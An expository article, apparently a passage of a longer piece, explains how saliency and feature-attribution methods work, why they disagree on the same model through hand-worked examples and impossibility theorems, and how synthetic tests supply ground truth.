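# Whether one saliency method can be trusted across task types, and when to choose the method by scenario

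## What does a saliency method compute?

A saliency method scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. For a loan application, they form a list with a number beside income, age and so on. Researchers also call these procedures feature attribution methods, and they use them mostly on neural networks, which have so many internal weights that a person can't see directly from them why an input led to an output.

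A common use of saliency methods is to check whether an image classifier relies on the object in the picture or on its background. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to rely on the background. They taught it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw maps of the image regions behind the same ten predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The study was small and had no comparison group, so part of the shift may have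 come from seeing the photographs a second time.

Those maps were right about the snow, but saliency maps can also be wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. In some training sets, a hospital tag was a clue to one age group. Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag even in models that ignored it. Their maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to a map that marks only the tag, on a scale where two random images score far below 0.1. When the clue was a blurred background, the maps failed to reveal that models relied on it. An engineer who believes such maps may reject a sound model or send a faulty one to a hospital. In a separate study with 200 people and a dog-breed classifier, participants who were not warned about the clue did not conclusively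 reject the faulty models, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Reliance on such clues is a practical danger. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) cites classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions that relied heavily on artefacts of their datasets.

### Attribution, baseline and faithfulness

Here, a model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a number. For a classifier, $f$ is the score of one class, usually the predicted one. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. An attribution is a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature.

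Many attributions also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for a feature being absent. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so the user has to choose a value for "absent". Common choices are a black image, a row of zeros or the average of the training data. With a black baseline, any method that multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$ gives a black pixel a score of zero because the pixel equals its baseline value, even if its darkness was what mattered.

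An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually uses, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person would expect to see. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, credit the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg and warn that comparisons with human annotations mix the two. For the wolf classifier, a crisp outline of the animal would have been plausible but unfaithful. The same problem arises with ordinary models. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that several networks still detect in the background after the object is gone from view. These include "basketball", which is associated with players and the court, and "bearskin", which is associated with military uniforms. For these networks, a map that neatly outlines the ball could well be unfaithful.

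A map can even look good without depending on the model at all. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, studied heatmaps as evidence that a photograph in a marketplace review is AI-generated, a setting where the platform must justify a rejection on appeal. One of their control maps is a blob in the middle of every image. Such maps win on benchmarks whose objects sit near the centre, although they are drawn without using a detector. Kuturin and colleagues therefore delete the region that a map highlights and check that the detector's score falls by more than it does for the best such control. They treat passing this test as necessary but not sufficient. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, similarly argues that judging attributions for tabular data by expert opinion or by agreement between methods is circular, since neither measures how well the attributions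 recover the true signal.

A saliency map can also look wrong because of the classifier rather than the saliency method. If a mammogram classifier doesn't use the lesion, a map that leaves the lesion blank is correct. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) separates the two cases by testing the classifier alone, without a map. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compares the drop in the classifier's score with the drop from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere.

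### Methods that use derivatives

Gradient-based methods work from the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The plain gradient,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

measures how fast the output moves when feature $i$ changes very slightly. Many implementations drop the sign. SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Input times gradient multiplies by the feature's value:

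$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, this product is $w_i x_i$, exactly what the feature adds to the output. In a nonlinear model, both formulas can miss a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both formulas give the only feature a score of zero, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1.

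Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. The terms under the integral, summed over the features, equal the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

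The straight line is only one possible path from baseline to input, and other paths give the same total but may divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a few reasonable axioms single out the straight line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves four replacements, each within a stated class of methods. These proofs justify choosing the straight line only if the user accepts the axioms.

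DeepLIFT reaches completeness without an integral. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two runs. Going backwards through the layers, its basic rule uses the ratio of a unit's change in output to its change in input where ordinary backpropagation would use a derivative. If $m_i$ is the resulting multiplier for feature $i$, then

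$$\phi_i = m_i \,(x_i - x'_i), \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

In the one-feature example, the output rose by 1 while $x$ rose by 2, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the score is again 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ below it in proportion to what they fed in:

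$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} a_k w_{kj}} \, R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight between the two. The relevance that arrives at the input is the attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero. There is a closer overlap too. In a network of ReLU units (which pass positive values and block negative ones) without bias terms, a common variant of LRP gives the same result as input times gradient, as Sarpong and Commey note. So a long list of methods can contain fewer distinct procedures than it has names.

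Grad-CAM applies only to convolutional networks, which process an image into grids of activations called feature maps. It takes the last set of these maps, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, and weights each by the average gradient of the class score $f_c$ over its $Z$ cells:

$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}.$$

The software then stretches the small grid $L$ to the size of the image. The grid's original size depends on the network. In the experiments in *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), the last grid was three cells by three, which is too coarse to outline an object.

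### Methods that remove features

Perturbation-based methods change or remove features and record what happens to the output. They need no derivatives, so they also work on models that have none. Occlusion is the most direct. It covers a patch $p$ of the image with grey, or with some other reference value, and takes the drop in output as the score of the patch:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced}).$$

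Occlusion builds the map by sliding a patch across the image. It can miss evidence that appears twice, because it covers only one patch at a time and the copy still visible may keep the output high.

LIME removes many parts at once. It cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the outputs:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

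Here $z$ ranges over the altered copies, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many patches can have a non-zero coefficient. These coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that relying on patches inherently limits what the method can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of present and absent patches can explain that label.

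Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and the rest sit at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average effect over all orders in which features could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

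Suppose $f = x_1 x_2$, with both features at 1 and a baseline of zeros. If the features are added one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. Occlusion would give each feature 1, for a total of 2, because removing either one reduces the product to 0.

The sum runs over every subset of the other features, which is out of reach for large inputs, so software estimates it. The sampling estimate draws $M$ random orders and averages the effect of adding the feature,

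$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big[ v(P_m \cup \{i\}) - v(P_m) \big],$$

where $P_m$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $m$. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, gets all the values from one regression. Like LIME it fits a linear model to outputs on random subsets, but with a particular weight for a subset of size $s$:

$$\pi(s) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{s} \, s \, (d - s)}.$$

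With four features, a subset of one or three gets weight 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125, so the nearly empty and nearly full subsets count most. The empty and full sets would have infinite weight, so the regression has to match them exactly. The fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression uses all subsets, and approximate them when it uses a sample. Lundberg and Lee also prove that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions they consider desirable. The proof takes $v$ as given, so the user still has to decide what "absent" should mean.

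Learned masks turn the problem into a search. For each image, an optimiser looks for a mask $z$, with values from 0 (keep) to 1 (delete), that pulls the output down while deleting little:

$$\min_{z} \; f(x \text{ with } z \text{ deleted}) + \lambda \sum_i z_i + \mu \, \mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The last term penalises ragged masks, and the constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of the penalties on size and raggedness. The finished mask is the attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that trains a second network to produce masks in a single pass, but that network can make errors of its own.

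### What counts as a task type

Saliency methods can produce different results for the same prediction, and how well each method works may depend on the task. "Task type" here covers the kind of data, the kind of prediction and the signal structure.

The data may be images, text, tables, time series or graphs, and its type partly determines which methods are available, as with Grad-CAM. The prediction may be a class, a quantity or a forecast. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026), for instance, there is no object for a map to outline, so a reader's sense of what looks right helps little.

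Signal structure is the way features carry the information that determines the label. It can vary while everything else stays fixed. Katakam built three synthetic tables, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes, and trained a network of the same shape on each. In the linear table, every class score is a weighted sum of the same five features. In the interaction table, the scores are $x_0 x_1 + x_2$, $x_3 x_4 + x_5$ and $x_0 x_3 + x_1 x_4$, so the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The third table mixes sines, squares and products. All three tasks are tabular classification, so the task type alone does not identify the signal structure.

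The signal in an image can vary in the same way. It may add to the brightness of certain pixels or multiply it, and *AGOP as Explanation* includes both cases. It may be in one spot, like the hospital tag, or spread over the whole image. Kuturin and colleagues say the traces that image generators leave are spread out in this way. A feature unrelated to the label can also help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and whether it is "important" depends on whether the word means related to the label or useful to the model.

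### How to score an attribution

The designer of a synthetic task knows which features matter, so a saliency method's output can be compared with a ground-truth attribution $a_1, \dots, a_d$. Several scores are used for this comparison, and they measure different things.

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the two lists:

$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_i (\phi_i - a_i)^2.$$

A lower error is better, but the measure is sensitive to scale. Doubling every score in a perfect attribution raises the error, even though the ranking stays the same. A fair comparison therefore requires a common scale. Katakam, for example, divides each score's absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values, which also discards the sign.

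Rank correlation ignores scale and compares only the order. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks and runs from −1 to 1. When many features are irrelevant, the highest score a method can reach in practice can fall well below 1. In Katakam's linear table, 15 of the 20 features have a true score of exactly zero and share one tied rank. A method that puts the five relevant features on top in perfect order, but leaves small unequal scores on the other 15, reaches only about 0.76. The best method there scored 0.71, which is close to that practical maximum.

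Top-$k$ precision is the fraction of the $k$ truly most important features that also appear in the method's top $k$. With $k = 5$ and 20 features, random guessing scores 0.25 on average. If $k$ is larger than the number of features that matter for a prediction, features tied at zero importance fill the remaining places, and the score depends partly on chance.

Overlap, or intersection over union, suits images. It needs a cut-off that turns the heatmap into a marked region $A$, which it compares with the true region $B$:

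$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If both regions cover ten pixels and share five, the overlap is 5/15, or one third. The result depends on the cut-off and on whether the region marked as true is accurate. When Kuturin and colleagues asked editing tools to change a marked part of a photograph, the median share of changed area that fell outside the mark was 34.5% with one tool. *AGOP as Explanation* reports a score named "mIoU" that can be negative, which a ratio of areas never is, so its figures can't be compared with ordinary overlap.

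A cruder check uses only the location of the map's peak. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to treat a white square in the corner as the sign of a car. On images with the square, the peak fell inside it 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the peak still fell in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. It is unclear whether to count those as hits, since the network may be responding to the square's absence or the maps may be wrong.

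The share of attribution on noise features is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in N} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|},$$

where $N$ is the set of features with a true score of zero. Lower is better. An attribution that spreads its scores evenly over Katakam's linear table would get 0.75. One that puts everything on a single relevant feature would get a perfect 0 while missing the other four, so this score needs a ranking measure beside it.

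## Why do methods disagree about the same model?

Saliency methods can give different scores even for a function of two features, where anyone can check the arithmetic and neither sampling error nor poor training can explain the difference. This calls into question the assumption behind scoring a method against a ground-truth attribution, which is that only one set of scores is correct.

### Four functions worked by hand

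This example uses four models of two features, $a$ and $b$, with an input of $(1, 1)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The first model is linear, $2a + b$. The others reproduce logical operations when the features are 0 or 1. AND, written $ab$, is 1 only if both features are 1. OR, written $a + b - ab$, is 1 if at least one feature is 1. XOR, written $a + b - 2ab$, is 1 if exactly one feature is 1.

XOR makes a good first calculation. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $1 - 2b$, which is −1 at the input, so input times gradient gives $a$ a score of −1. Occlusion sets $a$ to 0. That raises the output from 0 to 1, so the "drop" is −1 as well. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the line from the baseline to the input, where $a = b = \alpha$:

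$$\int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.$$

For the Shapley value, the first feature added raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so feature $a$'s average over the two orders is 0. Feature $b$ gets the same scores as $a$ by symmetry. The same steps give the remaining scores in the table, which lists $a$'s score and then $b$'s.

| Function | Change from baseline | Input × gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
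|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a + b$ | 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| OR | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| XOR | 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

None of these numbers is a mistake. They are answers to different questions:

- **Occlusion:** how much does the output drop if this feature goes and the other stays? With OR, it doesn't drop at all.
- **Shapley value:** how much does the feature add, on average, if the features arrive in random order? With OR, whichever comes first adds everything, hence ½ each.
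- **Integrated Gradients:** if both features rise from the baseline at the same pace, how much of the change in output comes through this one?
- **Input times gradient:** how much would the output drop if the slope at the input continued unchanged all the way to the baseline?

Reading all four as "importance" can mislead. Removing both features in OR takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion's zeros don't mean that the model ignores them. The Shapley zeros for XOR don't mean that either, since changing either feature alone flips the output. They are zero because the outputs at the input and the baseline are equal, so the Shapley values must sum to zero, and symmetric features get equal values.

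The methods in the table match in pairs, which makes them look more alike than they are. They no longer match for the function $a^2 b$. This function equals AND whenever the features are 0 or 1, so occlusion still gives (1, 1) and the Shapley values are still (½, ½), since both depend only on the four combinations of 0 and 1. Input times gradient gives (2, 1), and Integrated Gradients gives (⅔, ⅓). Two networks that make identical predictions on every yes-or-no input can therefore receive different gradient-based attributions, because the gradients depend on how each network behaves between 0 and 1, where there may be no data.

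The product $ab$ causes the disagreement in the table. Each of the four functions has the form $pa + qb + r\,ab$. Input times gradient and occlusion give $a$ a score of $p + r$, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give it $p + r/2$. If $r$ is zero, all four methods agree. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They show that the scores of fourteen methods are all weighted sums of features' individual and joint effects, and that the methods differ mainly in the weights.

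Deng and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a study room by the score $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three objects in view, the score is 5. Occlusion gives the book the whole joint effect of 2, for an attribution of 5, while the Shapley value gives it a third of that effect, for 3⅔. Occlusion also gives the desk and the lamp 2 each, so its attributions add up to 9. Deng and colleagues consider this a fault because it counts the joint effect three times. They favour methods that divide it exactly once, such as the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. But for a user who wants to know how far the score would fall without the book, the correct answer is 5, not 3⅔. The joint effect also need not be divided among single features. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler,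 Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends Integrated Gradients to cover interactions between features.

The agreement on $2a + b$ is no accident either. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any method that has completeness (its scores add up to the change from the baseline), gives zero to features the model never uses, and is linear, which means that for a sum of two models it returns the sum of their attributions. They prove that for a smooth model the scores equal

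$$\nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $x_0$ is any reference point, and $R$ is what remains of the model after its linear approximation at $x_0$. For a linear model $R$ is zero, so all such methods coincide. Otherwise the second term is at most $L_x d M / 2$ in length, where $M$ is the model's largest curvature, $d$ the number of features and $L_x$ a limit on how much the scores can move when the model's outputs change slightly. So more curvature leaves more room for disagreement. The bound doesn't cover every method in the table, because Integrated Gradients has no such limit $L_x$ in general: a tiny ripple in the output can have very steep slopes.

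### Eight methods as local linear fits

The worked example treats each method as a separate formula. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, derive eight of them from one recipe. Start from the input $x_0$, make altered copies of it, and find the simple model $g$ that best imitates $f$ on those copies:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

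Here $\xi$ is the random alteration, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from (the "neighbourhood"), and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$. The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains linear models, and the fitted coefficients are the attribution. The eight methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear model has to match |
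|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise added, with its width shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a LIME variant) | Random noise added | Outputs |
| Input × gradient | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random subsets of features set to zero, with copies closer to the input counting more | Outputs |
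| KernelSHAP | Random subsets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero at a time | Drops in output |

The methods that match slopes follow quickly from the recipe. The slopes of a linear model are its coefficients $w$, so with added noise the task is to minimise the average of $\lVert \nabla f(x_0 + \xi) - w \rVert^2$. The mean minimises an average squared distance, so $w$ is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, this becomes the plain gradient. If the alteration instead scales the input by $\alpha$, the chain rule adds a factor of $x_0$, and the average becomes $x_0 \odot \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\nabla f(\alpha x_0)]$, which is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. For AND at $(1, 1)$, the gradient at $(\alpha, \alpha)$ is $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Averaging over all $\alpha$ from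 0 to 1 gives ½ for each feature, and keeping $\alpha$ close to 1 gives 1, as in the first table.

Han and colleagues checked the derivations on networks trained to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics. For 100 test cases, they compared each method's output from standard software with that of its matching fit. The two were very similar, and each method was closer to its own fit than to the others.

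Some methods, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not fit the recipe. Occlusion fits it only loosely, because its linear model has one coefficient per feature and one number to match per feature. It therefore matches perfectly whatever $f$ looks like, which hardly makes it an approximation of the model. The recipe explains more about the other seven methods, where the choice of neighbourhood changes what the linear model has to approximate.

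Methods can also disagree when features don't interact. For $2a + b$ at the input $(1, 5)$, the plain gradient is (2, 1) and ranks $a$ first. Input times gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give (2, 5) and rank $b$ first. The first table doesn't show this because both inputs were 1. The methods disagree because they measure different things, either of which a bank might reasonably want. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the rate at which the output changes with a feature, while the other five methods give the feature's contribution at its current value.

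### How often practitioners meet the problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. They meant different top features, a different order, or opposite signs, rather than different raw scores, which nearly all of them considered incomparable across methods. One recalled seeing a bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against denial in another.

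The researchers then compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. On a network trained on criminal-justice records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The local-fit account correctly predicted which gradient-based methods would agree on the tabular data. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, while every pair across these two groups disagreed strongly. Disagreement was at least as large for neural networks as for logistic regression, as expected if curvature adds to it.

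The account is less complete for other data. LIME and KernelSHAP, which follow the same recipe with different weights, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images, where both scored the same patches. On news text, KernelSHAP's rank correlation with other methods was only about 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. The theory describes what each method converges to, but not how the weights, the number of features and the sampling together affect the result of a particular run.

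In a survey that presented practitioners with conflicting explanations, 86% of responses showed that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

Even two programs that both compute "Shapley values" can disagree. Sarpong and Commey point out that they may define an absent feature differently, and that the definitions agree in general only when the features are independent. Suppose $b$ is always a copy of $a$, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model is $f = a$. At $(1, 1)$, a program that replaces absent features with random values from the data gives $a$ a score of ½ and $b$ a score of 0. A program that predicts absent features from the ones present gives each a score of ¼, because $a$ can be predicted from $b$, even though the model never uses $b$. The first attribution describes the model's formula, while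 the second also includes the dependence between the features.

Correlated features cause a separate problem because retraining a model can change which of them it relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and they checked the mathematics in the proof language Lean. They get around this limit by averaging over an ensemble of models. Their result concerns which of two near-duplicate features to rank first, whereas the two theorems below apply even when every feature is independent.

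### The no free lunch theorem

If each method fits the model in its own neighbourhood, then a good fit in one place may be poor in another. Han and colleagues turn this into what they call a no free lunch theorem. It starts by measuring how far the model $f$ is from anything in the class of simple models:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x),$$

with the loss now evaluated at the single point $x$. This is the worst error of the best possible simple model over the whole input space. The theorem says that however well an explanation $g^*$ fits in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood of the same input where its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

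The proof starts with the point $x_{\text{adv}}$ where $g^*$ has its largest error. That error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, because $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve. The second neighbourhood is the line segment from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$, so it includes the point where $g^*$ does worst.

AND is an example, with features that range from 0 to 1, simple models that are linear with a constant term, and absolute error as the loss. The best overall fit is $\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b - \tfrac14$, which is off by ¼ at each of the four corners, so $d$ is ¼. An explanation that matches the slopes at $(1, 1)$ is $a + b - 1$. It is nearly perfect very close to that point, but at $(0, 0)$ it predicts −1 where the model gives 0. Its worst error on the line between the two points is 1, well above ¼.

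This result is weaker than its name suggests. The proof constructs the bad neighbourhood and doesn't show that any real task involves one. For example, the point $x_{\text{adv}}$ might be a loan applicant with an impossible combination of age and income. One bad point at the end of the line is enough for the proof, even if the average error along the line is small. The theorem also doesn't show that another method does better in the second neighbourhood. If the model is itself linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem is vacuous.

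The same paper's experiments are better evidence that the choice matters in practice. On the life-expectancy network, the researchers changed the features each method ranked least important and recorded how much the prediction shifted. A smaller shift meant a better ranking. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient performed best, but when they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient performed best. The pattern also held on a home-loan dataset and when they changed the top-ranked features instead.

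Both ways of perturbing a feature are common, so the ranking changed here without a specially constructed neighbourhood. But each group of methods scored best on the test most similar to how it calculates attributions. A developer who tests attributions by setting features to zero therefore favours methods that compare features with zero.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The no free lunch theorem concerns how well a linear model imitates $f$. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) starts instead from three kinds of question a user might have: how the model behaves near a given input, whether it relies on a spurious feature, and what a person could change to get a different decision (known as recourse). For example, a rejected loan applicant might ask whether higher savings would help.

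The theorems in "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" cover every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The other main condition is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which means roughly that a model can behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no rule for turning a feature's attribution into a yes or no answer is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. In the worst case over the class of models, any such rule's rate of correct answers when the truth is yes and its rate when the truth is no add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

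One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three models:

- $f_1(t) = t$;
- $f_2(t) = 2t$ up to $t = \tfrac34$, and $3 - 2t$ after that;
- $f_3(t) = 2t$ up to $t = \tfrac12$, and 1 after that.

All three functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Each has only one feature, so completeness requires that feature's score to be 1. But if $t$ is savings and the output is a credit rating, saving slightly more raises the rating under $f_1$, lowers it under $f_2$ and leaves it unchanged under $f_3$. Because the score is the same in all three cases, no rule can use it to determine whether saving slightly more helps. By linearity, the same argument applies to models that add up one such curve per feature, so the failure can occur without interactions between features.

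A score of zero can also mislead. Han and colleagues use sine curves to show how methods that switch features off can go wrong. The simplest case is $\sin(\pi t)$ at $t = 1$. The output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give zero, even though the slope at the input is about −3.1. An auditor who took the zero as proof that a model ignores a feature such as a hospital tag could be badly mistaken.

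Like the no free lunch theorem, this is a worst-case result. It shows that a class of models contains some that the attribution cannot distinguish, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. If the user knows that the model is linear, the attribution is enough to answer the question. Methods outside the theorem's conditions can also fail. Occlusion, for example, is not complete in general, but it also gives 1 for all three savings models.

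### Narrower questions

Despite these results, a method that fails as a general guide to a model can still be exactly right for a narrower purpose. For the three savings models, the plain gradient at the input is 1, −2 and 0, which is what the applicant needs if the change is small. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed in this local setting. The gradient would be a poor guide to a large change, since a curve can be flat at the input and rise steeply further on.

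For a larger change, the applicant can run the model on the new values instead of relying on an attribution. With savings raised from 1 to 1.1, the three models output 1.1, 0.8 and 1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach more generally, because once the user has stated the task, evaluating the model many times can outperform more complex attribution methods. Checking one planned change takes a single extra evaluation, but checking every combination of twenty features takes far more. These checks can also miss abrupt changes in the model's output between the tested points.

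Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an attribution summarises a complicated function, much as a mean or median summarises a dataset. Different methods give such different results that they cannot all be formalising the same idea of "important". The paper argues that feature attribution methods mostly lack a clear link to any question a person would ask, and that researchers should state which specific question a method can answer. That criticism seems right about the word "important" but too harsh on some of the methods. Occlusion has a clear meaning for anyone who cares about the effect of removing one feature and has a sensible value to replace it with. The Shapley value is harder to defend this way, because few users have a practical question about features arriving in random order. It appeals more as a way to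 divide a total fairly.

Bordt and colleagues are also sceptical that benchmarks can settle what an attribution means. They note that nobody would run a contest between the mean and the median on representative datasets, because the two describe different things. In the worked example, XOR at $(1, 1)$, the winning saliency method would depend on which attribution the test's designer declared correct. Integrated Gradients would get a perfect score if the designer chose (0, 0) because the output hasn't changed from the baseline. Occlusion would win, once the signs are dropped, if the designer chose (1, 1) because changing either feature alone would flip the output.

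## How can a synthetic scenario supply the right answer?

The designer of a synthetic test can justify calling one attribution correct in four ways: from the rule that generated the data, from a trained model whose reasoning the designer has checked, from a network whose weights the designer set by hand, or from experiments that remove parts of the input. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen proposals for such tests on images alone. Together, the proposals covered 32 explanation methods, and most did not analyse earlier proposals. The reviewers found no consensus on how best to evaluate explanations. They also write that each prediction has only one correct explanation, but the scores for AND and OR are evidence against this.

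### Ground truth from the data

The simplest source of ground truth is the rule that produced the labels, as in Katakam's tables. The review describes several versions that use images. One stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless pattern in random order. Only the digit determines the label, so a correct map highlights the digit's half of the image. Another shows a circular frame and a square frame, and the class depends on which has more area. When the circle is larger, its pixels should get positive scores and the square's pixels negative ones.

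The weakness is that the rule describes the labels, while a saliency method is supposed to describe the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near an edge, and the other showed round objects in similar positions. The network classified both images correctly, but when the researchers tested it on the central and edge objects separately, they found that it had learned to use only the edge objects. An attribution that left the central object blank would therefore have been faithful to the model, but wrong when judged against a ground truth taken from the design.

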